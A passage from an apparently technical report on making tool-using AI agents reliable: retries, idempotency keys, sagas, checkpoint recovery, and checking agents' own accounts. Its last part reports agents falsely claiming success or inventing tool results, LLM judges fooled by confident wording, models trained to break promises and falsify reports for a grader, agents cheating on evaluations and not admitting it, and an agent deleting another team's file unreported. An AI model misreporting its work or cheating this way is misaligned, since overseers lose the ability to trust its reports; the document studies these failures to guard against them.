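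Losing `ping` matters less than it might seem, because a server can keep answering heartbeats while it fails every real request, as the Azure incidents showed. A progress report is better evidence because it concerns the job itself, and MCP lets a client restart its timeout whenever one arrives. The specification also recommends a maximum timeout that no report can extend. This limit is sensible because the only firm requirement on the progress value is that it increase each time, which an agent stuck in a loop can easily meet.

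The July version of MCP makes resumable tasks close to essential for long work over HTTP. According to Model Context Protocol (2026), a client can no longer reconnect to a broken response stream and has to send the request again under a new identifier. The server must treat the disconnection as a cancellation. A network fault of a few seconds can therefore end a twenty-minute job and make the client start again.

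With the Tasks extension, the server can return a task identifier instead of a result, but only after it has stored the task durably. The client polls at an interval the server suggests, and should save the identifier to disk so it can resume polling after a crash. The server also states how long it will keep the task before it may delete it. This period has to be longer than any outage the client is meant to survive. The client has to read the result as well as the status, because a tool call that returned `isError` still counts as "completed".

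If the reply containing the identifier is lost, the client cannot find the task, because the extension has no request that lists tasks. A2A has such a request, so its clients can look for a task they lost track of. An A2A client can also resubscribe to a running task, and it first receives the task's current state. Alternatively, when the task changes, the agent can call a web address that the client has registered. These calls can fail or arrive twice, so a careful client still polls occasionally.

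Cancelling a job doesn't undo it. An MCP server may ignore a cancellation if the work has finished or cannot be stopped, and under the Tasks extension it only has to acknowledge the request, so a cancelled task can still end as "completed". The specification advises clients to ignore any response that arrives after a cancellation. Ignoring it is harmless for a weather query, but after a payment the late response may be the best evidence of what happened, so the client should at least log it. A cancellation also has to reach every server and agent further down the chain, or they will keep doing unwanted work.

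### Which errors deserve another try

Retrying helps only if the next attempt could turn out differently. *PALADIN* (Vuddanti, Chittiprolu and colleagues, 2025), a project that trains agents to recover from failed tool calls, lists common errors with a recommended response to each. The main ones are below, with their HTTP status codes where they have them.

| Error | Response |
|---|---|
| Malformed request (400) | Correct the arguments before calling again |
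| Invalid credentials or no permission (401, 403) | Stop and report the problem |
| Not found (404) | Check the address, then try another tool |
| Internal server error (500) | Wait and retry, but report the failure after three or four attempts |
| Service unavailable (503) | Wait as long as the server asks, or use increasing delays |
| Timeout | Wait and retry |

According to the Amazon Builders' Library, a "not found" error can be temporary, because a new record may take a moment to reach every copy of a database. Retrying after a timeout is safe only if repeating the action does no harm, since the first request may have gone through.

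An agent has an advantage over ordinary software in the first row. A conventional program that sends a malformed request will send the same one again, but a model can read the error message and fix the arguments. The message needs to explain what was wrong and whether another attempt could help. A2A recommends that servers use different codes for temporary and permanent failures, and lets them suggest when to retry. After a tool execution error in MCP, the model usually has only the text the tool's author wrote.

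### Spacing and limiting the retries

Immediate retries can turn a slight overload into an outage. Google describes a server that can handle 10,000 requests a second and receives 10,100. It rejects 100, and the clients send them again a second later on top of the normal traffic. The server then rejects 200, then 300, and so on, and less and less of its work is useful.

The usual remedy is exponential backoff, in which the client doubles its wait after each failure, up to some maximum. If the first wait is one second, the next three are 2, 4 and 8 seconds. But clients that failed at the same time would also retry at the same time, so each should add jitter, a random variation in the delay. A common method is to wait a random time between zero and the current backoff delay. Jitter matters for teams of agents, which often start at the same moment and hit the same rate limit.

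Backoff spreads retries out but doesn't limit how many there are. Google's *Handling Overload* describes limiting each request to three attempts and letting a client retry only while retries make up less than 10% of its requests. If servers were rejecting most requests, three attempts each would nearly triple the traffic, but the 10% rule would keep it to about 1.1 times the original level. A percentage works less well for a single agent, because 10% of twenty calls is only two retries. A fixed number of retries per task, together with the task's deadline, is easier to apply.

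A circuit breaker stops all calls to a service once errors pass a threshold. After a pause, it typically lets a test call through to check whether the service has recovered. Amazon's engineers are wary of circuit breakers because they can delay recovery and give a system a second mode of behaviour that is hard to test. The engineers prefer a token bucket, an allowance that each retry draws on. When the allowance runs out, the client can retry only at a fixed, slow rate.

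The case for circuit breakers is stronger with agents. Most of the MCP failures Iannillo and colleagues counted were permanent, but some of their agents kept retrying. A breaker would have immediately returned a clear message that the tool was unavailable, and the agents could have planned around it.

### Why one layer should own the retries

Retries multiply when several layers make them. Suppose the database behind the stock tool is overloaded. The client calls the stock server three times, the server calls its database library three times for each of those calls, and the library sends each query three times. The database receives 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 queries for one tool call. If the agent reads the error and makes the same tool call three times in all, the database receives 81. If each query takes ten seconds to fail, the agent spends 13.5 minutes learning that the database is unavailable,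 even with no pauses between attempts.

Engineers at Google and Amazon conclude that only one layer should retry. At Google, the layer directly above the one that rejected the request retries. If its attempts fail, it passes up an error that means the layers above should not retry. The Amazon Builders' Library recommends retrying at a single point for most operations, and notes that retrying at the top can waste work that lower layers have already done.

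The best place to handle an agent's retries is usually the client code that makes the tool call. That code can wait without running the model, count its attempts exactly and keep to the deadline. The builder then has to turn off retries in the libraries that the client code uses. If the tool's server belongs to another company and makes its own retries, the client should make only one attempt.

The model also has to stop retrying. The client can report to the model that it made three attempts over forty seconds and that the tool is unavailable for now. The model may call the tool again anyway, so the client should refuse further calls until the breaker allows them. It should count failures per tool rather than per identical request, because an agent often changes its arguments slightly between attempts. But if a call failed because the request was malformed, the client should let a corrected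 call through.

### What training adds

The model still has to choose what to do when an error calls for a different request, another tool or an honest report of failure. Vuddanti and colleagues tested whether a model can learn to make this choice. They created more than 50,000 training examples by inserting failures into records of agents using tools and having GPT-5 write suitable recoveries. When the trained agent meets an error, the system also finds the most similar case in a list of about 55 failures and applies its recovery action.

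With Google's Gemma 3 12B model, the agent recovered from 89.68% of failures, up from 23.75%. (The abstract also gives the higher figure as 89.86%, apparently a transposition of digits.) The average number of steps per task rose from about 2.1 to 3.2. The share of failures after which the agent falsely claimed success fell from 71% to 17%.

The training accounts for only part of this. Vuddanti and colleagues also tested the trained models without the list, and tested untrained models with a checker that detected errors and could usually consult a set of prepared recovery actions. The figures are the percentage of failures recovered.

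| Model | Neither | Checker and prepared actions, no training | Training, no list | Training and list |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | 23.75 | 76.34 | 61.4 | 89.68 |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 37.68 | 81.74 | 73.3 | 94.67 |
| AM-Thinking V1 | 49.87 | 89.91 | 81.2 | 96.08 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 21.83 | 63.44 | 48.6 | 79.77 |

All four models did better with the list of prepared actions alone than with training alone. A builder can therefore get much of the benefit by writing down what to do about each error, which is far cheaper than training a model.

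The absolute figures are less reliable. GPT-5 graded the runs using guidelines that listed the expected recovery strategies, which favours any system that can look up a recommended response. The paper reports that the method also works on errors missing from the list, but after rounding, the recovery rates for these errors are the same as in the main test, so it is unclear how well the method generalises. The models tested are also far weaker than the best models of late 2026, which may recover more often without help.

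GPT-5 also simulated the tools, so the agents' retries didn't affect any real account or stock record. An agent that repeated a payment after a timeout could therefore count as having recovered, even if a real bank would have charged the customer twice.

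## Making a repeated action safe when it may already have happened

When a call to pay a $400 invoice times out, the client can give up, which may leave the supplier unpaid, or send the call again, which may pay the supplier twice. The Two Generals' Problem shows that no number of confirmations between the client and the bank can guarantee that they agree on whether the payment went through.

### The two generals problem

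Two armies wait on opposite sides of an enemy city. They will win if they attack together, and an army that attacks alone will be destroyed. The generals can communicate only by messenger, and the enemy may capture any messenger. The first general sends "attack at nine" but can't know whether the message arrived, so the second general sends a confirmation. Now the second general can't know whether the confirmation arrived, and a confirmation of the confirmation has the same problem.

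No scheme works. If some fixed exchange of messages did, there would be a shortest one. The sender of its last message can't tell whether it arrived, so that general attacks either way. The other general must then attack even if the message is lost, or one army would sometimes attack alone. The exchange would therefore work without its last message, which contradicts its being the shortest.

*Knowledge and common knowledge in a distributed environment* (Halpern and Moses, 1990) traces the difficulty to the need for common knowledge. Each general must know the plan, know that the other knows it, know that the other knows this, and so on without end. *Common knowledge revisited* reports their proof that if messages may always be lost, the only correct protocols are those in which neither general ever attacks.

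Paying an invoice is easier than coordinating an attack because the two sides don't have to act together. The bank can pay as soon as a request arrives, and the client can resend the request until it gets an answer. The supplier will receive exactly $400 as long as the bank can recognise a repeated request.

### At most once and at least once

A client that sends each request once and never retries provides at-most-once delivery. If the request is a payment, the client never pays twice but sometimes fails to pay. Retrying until a confirmation arrives gives at-least-once delivery, which sometimes results in paying twice. Ideally, every action would happen exactly once, but Brooker (2014), in a personal blog post, knows of no neat way to guarantee this for every kind of side effect and suspects that none exists. For example, a worker that takes a task from a queue can always crash between doing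 the task and recording that it is done.

Brooker's simplest practical remedy is to make the action idempotent, meaning that it has the same effect whether the server carries it out once or several times. At-least-once delivery is then safe. Some actions, such as setting a customer's status to "active", are already idempotent. Sending a welcome email is not, because the customer receives another email each time the server repeats the action.

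### How an idempotency key works

An idempotency key makes almost any action safe to repeat. It is an identifier that the client attaches to a request so that the server can recognise a repeat. For the invoice, the steps are:

1. The client generates a random key and saves it to disk along with the request.
2. The client sends the request and the key to the bank.
3. The bank finds that the key is new. It makes the payment and stores the key and the result in a single database transaction, so a crash can't leave one without the other.
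4. The confirmation gets lost, and the client times out.
5. The client sends the same request with the same key.
6. The bank finds the key in its records and returns the stored result without paying again.

If the first request never arrived, the bank makes the payment at step 5. If the first request arrives after the retry, the bank treats it as the repeat. The client doesn't need to know which happened. Li (2026), in *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?*, proves that retrying with the same key until an answer comes is safe whether the request was lost, completed, half completed, delivered twice or still on its way. The proof assumes that the server acts on each key at most once and that an interrupted batch resumes where it stopped.

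Servers keep idempotency keys for a limited time. The default in *Agent-First Tool API* (2026) is 24 hours, so an agent that resumes on Monday could repeat a payment from Friday. MCP lets a server mark a tool as idempotent, but only as a hint, and Li argues that the protocol needs a standard argument for passing keys. MCP's request identifier can't serve as the key because it changes when the client resends a request.

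### Why the client should fix the key

A language model writes each request afresh, so a retry may have different wording or a new reference number.

In *ACRFence*, Zheng, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested what happens when an agent crashes and is restored from a checkpoint, a saved copy of its earlier state. Their agent transferred money through a simulated bank, which detected repeats using a reference number that the agent generated. The checkpoint was saved just before the transfer, and the crash came just after it. In all ten trials, the restored agent generated a new number, so the bank paid twice. In ten trials without a checkpoint, the bank never paid twice. Zheng and colleagues point out that a dishonest payee who runs one of the agent's tools could cause such a crash on purpose.

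Li's results suggest that the main danger is losing the earlier request from the model's input. Li's agents could still see their first attempt when they retried, and only two of the retries Li examined changed the key, one by adding "-retry1" to the end. Both caused duplicates, while none of the 432 retries that reused the original key did. Another 56 retries followed a first attempt with no key, and 68% of those caused duplicates.

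One alternative is to compute the key from the request. In *Agent-First Tool API*, the software uses only the fields listed in each tool's definition. If these are the payee and the amount, a reworded note doesn't change the key. But if the agent has to pay the same supplier another $400 that afternoon, the bank returns the morning's result without an error, and the second invoice stays unpaid. The job queue that Waldo and colleagues describe had the same problem.

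The key should therefore identify the intended action, and the client should assign it once, outside the model. When the agent first decides to pay invoice 1182, the client saves the invoice number, the exact request and a new key. It uses this record for every later attempt to pay that invoice, even after a restart or if another agent takes over. The client replaces any key the model supplies, as Li recommends. It should also send the saved request instead of the model's new version, because some payment services, including Stripe, reject a reused key if the request details have changed.

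The client still has to recognise when a new call repeats an earlier intended action. An invoice or order number makes this easy. An email may have no such number, but the client can number the steps of a plan before the agent starts them. Zheng and colleagues propose using a second model to compare each call made after a restore with the log. If the intention is the same, the agent gets the recorded result. If it differs, the software blocks the call until someone explicitly starts a new branch. They have not built this yet, and the second model could misjudge a call or be deceived.

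### Testing a key made from content and time

Mansoor, Phadke and Rana (2026), in *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures*, describe a wrapper, a layer of code around each tool, that uses this key:

k = hash(agent_id, action_type, payload, timestamp_bucket)

A hash is a value computed from data that almost certainly changes if the data does. The payload is the request's content. The time bucket is a fixed period, such as five minutes, so an identical request made much later counts as a new action.

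If the agent's first request has the note "Invoice 1182" and its second has "Payment for invoice 1182", the payloads differ, so the keys differ and the bank pays twice.

The server can also fail to recognize an identical retry if it falls into a different time bucket from the original request. With five-minute buckets that start on the hour, a request at 10:04:50 and a retry at 10:05:10 get different keys. If requests are equally likely at any moment, a retry after a delay d has a d/B chance of falling into the next bucket, where B is the bucket length and d is shorter than B. For a 20-second delay, this is about 7% with five-minute buckets and 0.6% with one-hour buckets. But longer buckets make the server more likely to treat a second genuine request as a repeat. The key also changes if another agent takes over the task, because it includes the agent's identifier.

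The wrapper's own retries avoid these problems because they all use the same key. The problems can occur when the wrapper gives up and the model makes a new call, or when the agent restarts. In both cases the software computes the key again, whereas a saved key would still match the original.

### Checking before trying again

Many tools don't accept keys. The client then has to find out whether the action has already happened before it retries, and this check is the main part of Mansoor and colleagues' method. They consider four kinds of ambiguous failure:

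- **Timeout after dispatch.** The server has started or finished the action, but its response doesn't reach the agent in time.
- **Delayed visibility.** The action has worked, but a read soon afterwards returns the old state.
- **Partial success.** Only some of the effects occur. For example, the invoice record exists but has no amount.
- **Stale conflict.** The action fails because someone else has changed the record since the agent last read it.

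For each action, a programmer writes a check of its postcondition, a statement about the world that must be true if the action has worked. The wrapper passes on any clear success or clear failure. If the response is ambiguous, it waits and runs the check. If the check returns true, the wrapper reports success. If it returns false, the wrapper sends the request again with the same key. If it returns unknown, the wrapper waits longer and checks again. When the attempts run out, the wrapper reports failure.

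Anyone who copies the published algorithm should change its ending. The algorithm reports an unknown outcome as a failure, which can lead the model to repeat the action. It also returns failure after the last retry without reading the response to that retry. The wrapper should run a final check and be able to report to the model that the outcome is unknown.

Mansoor and colleagues tested the wrapper in a simulator on two tasks. In the customer task, the agent creates a customer record, activates the customer and sends exactly one welcome message. In the invoice task, it updates a row, creates a matching record and marks it as recorded. They ran each task 25 times at each of three fault levels, with and without the wrapper, for 300 runs in all. The chance of a timeout was 5% at the low level, 20% at the medium and 35% at the high, and the other faults rose similarly.

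| Task and fault level | Success without wrapper | Success with wrapper | Runs with duplicates, without wrapper | Runs with duplicates, with wrapper |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Customer, low | 92% | 100% | 20% | 0% |
| Customer, medium | 84% | 100% | 44% | 16% |
| Customer, high | 64% | 100% | 72% | 20% |
| Invoice, low | 100% | 100% | 32% | 0% |
| Invoice, medium | 96% | 96% | 52% | 16% |
| Invoice, high | 96% | 100% | 76% | 20% |

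The fall in duplicates at the high fault level is too large to be chance. By Mansoor and colleagues' own figures, the reduction passes the usual 5% significance test in only four of the six settings, although they call it significant in all six. With 25 runs, a perfect score is also compatible with a true success rate of about 87%. The wrapped agent was scored as successful in every high-fault run of the customer task, even though it caused duplicates in a fifth of them. This may be because the published success condition for that task covers the customer's status and activation date but not the number of messages.

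A separate test on the customer task, at the medium level, compared three methods. Retrying without checking succeeded in about 58% of runs, checking without retrying in about 80%, and the full method in about 72%. The gap between the last two could easily be chance, but there is no sign in this test that the retry helped, and each retry is another opportunity for a fault. The simulated faults also favour checking alone, because the timeouts come after the server has begun the work. If requests were often lost on the way to the server, an agent that only checked would leave many tasks undone.

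The experiment used one small model, Gemini Flash-Lite, and hand-written checks for two tasks. The comparison agent was unusually careless because its prompt told it to retry without checking. Li retested the wrapper with four newer models. The share of runs in which every action happened exactly once rose from 59% to 62% for the weakest model but hardly changed for the three strongest, which were already checking before they retried. For Claude Opus 5.5, it was 77% both with and without the wrapper.

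### When the check comes too early

A check made just after a write can be wrong if it reads a copy of the data that the service hasn't updated yet. The correct result in the wrapper's terms would be "unknown", but a lookup in the old copy usually finds no record, so a simple check returns "false".

Li measured the effect of out-of-date reads in 25,930 runs, using nine models and six simulated services. When a confirmation had been lost and the agent checked before retrying, the agent duplicated the action in 13.4% of runs if reads could be out of date and in 0.8% if they were always current.

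Even a check that reads fully up-to-date data can't detect a request that is still on its way. Li proves that no policy based only on checking can solve this. The first request may be lost for good or only delayed, and in both cases the agent sees a timeout and then a check that finds nothing. Any policy that completes the task when the request is lost must eventually send it again, so it will also resend when the request is delayed, and if the delay is long enough, both requests go through. The strongest models caused duplicates in only 0.5% of runs when a confirmation was lost, but in 56% when the request was still on its way.

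If the service guarantees a maximum delay, the client can wait that long before it checks. Li compared this approach with using keys under two conditions. In the first, every late request took 90 seconds, and in the second, delays ranged from 40 seconds to two hours. The table shows the share of runs in which every action happened exactly once and the average simulated time per run.

| Policy | 90-second delay | Delay of 40 seconds to 2 hours |
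|---|---|---|
| The agent decides for itself | 39%, 2.9 minutes | 34%, 2.8 minutes |
| Wait 5 minutes, then check | 99%, 6.2 minutes | 67%, 6.1 minutes |
| Wait 1 hour, then check | not tested | 84%, 49.9 minutes |
| Every action accepts a key, and the client adds missing ones | 93%, 1.5 minutes | 94%, 1.5 minutes |

Waiting works well when the maximum delay is short and known. Otherwise, keys are faster and safer. The remaining duplicates came from first attempts without a key or retries with a different one. Across Li's wider set of faults, letting every action accept a key cut the duplicate rate from 28% to 4% with no other change. The services were simulated and Li chose the faults, so these rates don't predict how often a real agent will duplicate an action.

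Li also found that automatic retries invisible to the model lowered exactly-once success from 72% to 50%, so a client should retry on its own only when the action is idempotent or has a key. A misleading check can be worse than no check. In Li's study, agents caused fewer duplicates with tools that offered no way to check whether the action had happened (13%) than with tools that did (about 30%). When they couldn't check, the strongest models asked a human operator in 87% of cases.

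### Undoing a task that stops halfway

A task may also stop after some of its actions have succeeded. An agent might book a flight and a hotel and then find that there is no train. The usual remedy is a saga, which Garcia-Molina and Salem introduced for databases in 1987. The designer divides the task into steps T₁, T₂, …, Tₙ and pairs each Tᵢ with a compensating step Cᵢ that reverses its effect. If Tⱼ fails, the software runs Cⱼ₋₁, …, C₂, C₁, undoing the latest completed step first.

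This rule assumes that a failed step did nothing. If the train booking timed out, it may still have gone through, so the software must either find out whether it did or cancel the train booking as well. That cancellation has to be harmless when there is nothing to cancel. Each compensating step is also a remote call that can get lost, so it needs its own key.

Chang and Geng (2025), in *SagaLLM*, apply the pattern to teams of agents, with a saved record of every action and separate agents that check each plan. Their evidence is case studies on four scheduling problems, with no success rates, and none of the four tests cancelling a real booking. But the failures they found in ordinary models support keeping the record outside the model. For example, after a traffic alert, DeepSeek R1 made a new plan that sent a driver to the airport, even though he was already there under the original plan.

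*Robust Agent Compensation (RAC)* (Perera, Hapuarachchi and colleagues, 2026) also moves the undoing out of the model. Its software logs every tool call. If a call fails, the software retries it, looks for an alternative, and finally runs the compensating steps in reverse order. A tool's author can name the matching undo tool in its MCP description. In one test, the agent had to book flights for three people, and the third booking always failed. With Gemini 2.5 Flash, RAC cleaned up correctly in two of three runs, SagaLLM in one, and ordinary agents in none. With GPT-5.4, every system failed in every run. Three runs are too few to rank the systems, and Perera and colleagues also had to repair SagaLLM's code before they could run it.

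If the system finds no undo tool for an action, it treats the action as having no side effects by default. A builder should reverse this default, because it is safer to assume that the action can't be undone.

A compensating step can also run correctly and still be the wrong thing to do. *DART* (2026) separates whether a step should be reversed from whether the software can reverse it, because later work may already depend on the result. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) points out that when several agents work at once, undoing one agent's actions may require coordination with the others.

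### Resuming from a log

Sometimes an agent's process crashes even though nothing is wrong with its task. Many frameworks then restart the agent from a checkpoint. According to *Safe to Resume?* (2026), the LangGraph framework repeats everything after the chosen checkpoint, including calls to models and tools. If the agent had already made a payment after that checkpoint, it may repeat the payment.

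As *LogAct* (2026) describes, durable execution systems such as Temporal and Restate record in a log the result of each step that might turn out differently a second time. After a crash, they rerun the program from the start but take those results from the log. This works best when a programmer has laid out the steps in advance, but an agent's model chooses each step as it goes. The log therefore has to include the model's outputs too, as *Tracking State Footprints* (2026) proposes. *AgentRewind* (2026) describes a system that does this. When it returns to an earlier point, it restores the preceding outputs and tool results from the log, so the agent doesn't write a new version of a request it has already sent.

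The system in *L3M* (2026) logs every action before performing it, but a crash after the action and before its result is recorded leaves a log entry with no outcome. The client then has to check with the provider or retry idempotently. The retry is safe if the log entry includes the idempotency key.

### Holding back what cannot be undone

*Atomix* (Mohammadi, Potamitis and colleagues, 2026) sorts actions by whether the software can undo or postpone them. It makes a hotel reservation immediately and cancels it if the task fails. An email can't be unsent, so Atomix holds it until the whole task is ready to commit (make its results final) and discards it if the task fails first. In the meantime, the agent gets a reply that the email is queued.

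They tested this with 500 emails that the software should not have sent, for example because a step failed or the agent's information was out of date. Atomix sent none of them. A saga sent 400, since it acts only after the damage is done, and restarting from a checkpoint sent 200. All the methods delivered the 500 legitimate emails. Two older methods also sent none of the unwanted emails, but they needed more code for each tool. When the researchers deliberately mislabeled the email tool, Atomix sent 300 of the unwanted emails, so the protection depends on someone classifying each tool correctly.

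Atomix stood out less in ordinary recovery. On 30 customer-service tasks with a 30% chance of a fault at each call, it finished 57% cleanly, compared with 53% for restarting from a checkpoint, a difference of one task. The other methods finished no more than 7% cleanly.

An action that was held back, such as the email, can still time out when the software sends it, so it needs a key like any other action. If a task has two irreversible actions, the first may succeed and the second fail, and no software on the agent's side can prevent this.

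The moment before release is also the natural point for a person to approve the action. *Cordon* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2026) likewise collects outgoing actions in an outbox and validates them before any leave. The approver should see the exact request that the client has saved, and the approval should cover only that request and its key. Otherwise, a restored agent may reuse the approval. In another test by Zheng and colleagues, an agent was restored to a checkpoint where it still held a manager's single-use approval to delete one customer's data. When the server checked only that the approval was genuine, both attempts to reuse it succeeded. When the server also kept a list of used approvals, it rejected every attempt.

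## Checking an agent's own account of what it did

When an agent stops, it usually writes a closing message that a user, a program or another agent relies on to decide what to do next. The message can be wrong even if every tool worked. It can be wrong in three ways, and detecting each one takes different evidence.

| Fault | Example | What exposes it |
|---|---|---|
| The agent reports an action that did not take effect | "Your refund of $686 has been processed", but the account shows no refund | The state of the account |
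| The agent reports a result from a tool it never called | "The stock system shows 14 pumps", but the agent never queried it | A record of the calls |
| The agent ignores a result it received | The stock tool returned 14, and the agent reports 41 | A comparison of the report with the recorded result |

An agent reports a false success when it says a task is done but the state of the world shows that it isn't. An agent fabricates when it states a specific result that is wrong or that its tools don't support. Fabrication can follow a faulty tool result, as it did in 6–26% of the runs with faults in *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate* (2026).

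### How often agents claim success after failing

*From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (Advani, 2026) analysed 9,876 published runs of tau2-bench, a benchmark in which agents handle customer service for an airline, a shop and a phone company. The runs came from eight model families, including Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro. After each run, a program compared the final state of the database with the state the task required, and 1,730 runs failed.

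Advani then sorted the failed runs by their closing messages. Phrases such as "successfully" or "all set" marked a false success, and "I cannot" or a transfer to a human marked an honest failure. False successes made up 45–48% of failures in the airline and retail domains but only 3% in telecom. Airline and retail together had about one false success for every seven or eight successful runs.

People who checked 200 of the labels agreed with 91.5% of them. The labels were based only on the closing message, so a run could count as a false success even if the agent accurately reported what it had done, such as cancelling a booking it should have left alone. But about a fifth of the failures were too ambiguous to classify, and some of those may also have been false successes.

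In telecom, the simulated customer can also check the state of the world, such as whether the phone has a signal. This may be why false success was so rare there. Advani treats this explanation as a hypothesis, since there was only one such domain, with 15 false successes.

False successes ranged from 13% of failures for GPT-5.2 to 79% for Qwen3-Max-Thinking, a model trained to reason at length. Its reasoning tended to contain arguments that the action should have worked, but no check of whether it had.

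Advani found the same problem in AppWorld, a benchmark in which coding agents use simulated personal apps and write "success" or "fail" to a database when they finish. The agents wrote "success" in 75.8% of the 1,879 failed runs with a recorded status, though the models were much older, such as GPT-4o and Llama 3. Advani excluded two of the four agent designs because they wrote "success" whenever they finished, so their status showed only that the agent had stopped.

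### Why confident language misleads a judge

Many operators monitor agents by having another language model read each transcript and judge whether the agent completed the task. Advani tested five such judges with five prompts each on 295 tau2-bench runs and measured their performance by AUROC, the probability that a judge gives a randomly chosen false success a higher suspicion score than a randomly chosen real success. Guessing would score 0.5, and a perfect judge would score 1.

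The highest score for any judge was 0.64, which Claude Sonnet 4.5 reached when Advani removed the closing message. With the message included, it scored 0.58, and giving it the full task specification, which the agent had not seen, raised that score only to 0.63.

The closing message answers the judge's question more directly than the rest of the transcript, but it can read the same whether or not the action worked. Regardless of what had happened, three of the judges rated runs with confident completion phrases 0.27–0.36 higher for completion, on a scale from 0 to 1, than runs in which the agent admitted failure. Judges therefore tend to flag failures that the agent has admitted but miss those it has hidden.

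Confident wording only partly explains the judges' poor results, because they still did poorly without it. When they were given only the customer's requests and the tools' outputs, the best score was 0.61. On AppWorld, where they were given only a list of calls, the best score was 0.54, and Advani suggests that they treated long sequences of calls as a sign of completed work. The best models of late 2026 are much more capable than these judges and may do better, but a transcript may still lack the evidence needed to tell whether the work was completed.

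A much simpler program did better. It counts words and two-word phrases, gives more weight to those that are rare across the runs, and learns from graded examples which ones go with false success. It reached an AUROC of 0.83 on tasks it had not seen in training. An operator who reviewed the 10% of runs it ranked most suspicious would see 72% of the false successes, compared with 13% for the best judge. Half of the flagged runs would be false alarms.

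The detector has learned what failed runs tend to look like in one domain, but it can't check whether a particular refund exists. Its AUROC fell to about 0.7 or below when Advani trained it on airline runs and tested it on retail runs, or the reverse. With 50 to 100 labelled examples of each kind from the new domain, its AUROC recovered to 0.79–0.83. In a preliminary test, rewriting honest admissions in a confident style changed the verdicts of both detectors and judges in about 20–25% of cases. Advani's recommendation to use the detector to choose which runs to check first seems right.

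### Reports with no tool call behind them

*Measuring What Tool-Using LLM Agents Actually Do* (Gurram, 2026) measures how often agents report tool results without having received any. It tested thirteen older models with simulated weather, calendar, medical and shopping tools. The rate ranged from 0% for GPT-4o and Qwen2.5-7B to 42.5% for Hermes 3, an 8-billion-parameter open-weight model. Gemini 2.0 Flash had a rate of 38.5%. These rates are lower bounds because the rule that identified such reports missed about a third of the cases that a language model flagged.

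Most of the problem came from the software around the models. Each model was supposed to write an action and then wait for the result, but nothing stopped it from writing a final answer in the same text, as though the action had already succeeded. When the software found a final answer, it ended the run without carrying out the action. This accounted for 462 of the 469 runs in which a proprietary model called no tool.

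The fix is to stop the model's output after an action, or to reject any final answer that follows an action the software hasn't carried out. The interface made a large difference for Qwen2.5-14B, which called tools in 61% of runs here and in 93.5% through its native tool-calling format.

People can miss these false reports too. Three annotators graded 100 answers against short descriptions of the tasks. Gurram's program checked the calls, the values sent, the resulting state and the values in the answer. Its grades differed from the annotators' majority grades on 18 answers. The correct tool outputs supported the program's grade in 16 of these and the annotators' in none. In eight of the 18, the agent had run no tool but described a plausible result.

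*ToolFailBench* (Soni, 2026) separates skipped tool calls from ignored results. It has 750 tasks from finance, medicine, law, cybersecurity and real estate that needed a tool. In these, the simulated tool returned a value different from the one the model probably remembered, so the answer showed whether the model had used the tool's result. Another 250 tasks needed no tool. The table gives results on the 750 tasks that needed a tool for four of the 19 models, including the best and the worst.

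| Model | Used the result correctly | Made no valid call | Ignored the result | Added invented data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.3 | 86.3% | 11.8% | 1.7% | 0.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 79.3% | 15.6% | 4.4% | 0.7% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 79.1% | 14.2% | 5.5% | 1.2% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 47.3% | 20.6% | 30.4% | 1.6% |

Skipping the call was the most common fault for every model except Llama 3.1 8B. This is the easiest fault to catch, because the client can record whether it made a call. A skipped call isn't always a false report, though, since the answer may not claim to come from a tool. The tasks also reward using a tool's value that conflicts with the model's prior knowledge. If a real tool had returned a wrong value, some of the models that ignored it would have been right.

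### A sender trained to be accepted

Electrical noise damages packets independently of how the receiver checks them, so an engineer can calculate how often a checksum will miss the damage. If the damage is random, a well-mixed 16-bit checksum misses about one in 65,536 damaged packets.

There is no such figure for an agent's report, because the checks influence how the model behaves. Developers train models partly by reinforcement learning, in which a grader scores the model's outputs and training makes high-scoring outputs more likely. If the grader can't distinguish a false report of success from a true one, both get the same score, which may be higher than the score for admitting failure. Training reduces the errors that the grader catches but doesn't discourage the ones it misses.

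Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, tested how strongly a model's behaviour depends on what it has learned about its grader. They took versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of a training run that included no safety training, and trained two copies of each version on invented documents. One copy's documents described a grader that rewards finishing the task by any means and company leaders who want honesty, while the other's described the reverse.

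Each copy then had to promise a supervisor not to use a file-editing tool, and could complete a coding task only by breaking the promise. The late version broke it 87% of the time if it had learned that the grader rewards completion, and 9% if it had learned that the grader rewards honesty. For the early version, the figures were 40% and 24%. The gap also grew from the early version to the late one in a second test, in which the model could complete its task only by falsifying a report.

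This is good evidence that training can make a model's honesty depend on what it expects its grader to reward. But the models tested were not released models, and the tests forced a choice between honesty and completing the task, so the results don't show how often a released agent misreports an ordinary task.

Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of safety tests launched in December 2026, covers current models. One test measures how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios. GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports rates of 4.1% for Claude Fable 5.2 and 50.9% for Grok 4.7. The estimates are quite uncertain (Claude Opus 5.5 also has a rate of 4.1%, with a range of 1.2% to 7.8%), but not uncertain enough to explain the gap between the Claude models and Grok.

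A low cheating rate does not show that an agent's reports are honest. Cheating here means actions such as tampering with the scorer or crossing a boundary. An agent could cheat and disclose it, or follow every rule and still report a refund that never went through. One example Faisal describes does involve reporting, in which an agent that had to free up space deleted a 9,100 MB file another team was using, then finished without filing a report.

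More direct evidence comes from the UK AI Security Institute's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, which covers cybersecurity tests in which every model tried to cheat at least some of the time. When researchers later asked the models about the cheating, the models did not reliably acknowledge it, and they described it as wrong less than half the time. Some models may have misunderstood the rules. Asking an agent whether it did what it reported is therefore a weak check, even with recent models.

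### The lost files

An agent can also act on its own false account. In July 2025, product manager Anuraag Gupta asked Gemini CLI, Google's command-line coding agent, to rename a folder and move its contents into a new subfolder. According to the AI Incident Database, the agent recognised that it could not rename the folder it was working in, and proposed creating the subfolder and then moving the files. The command to create the subfolder failed, but the agent did not notice and began moving the files.

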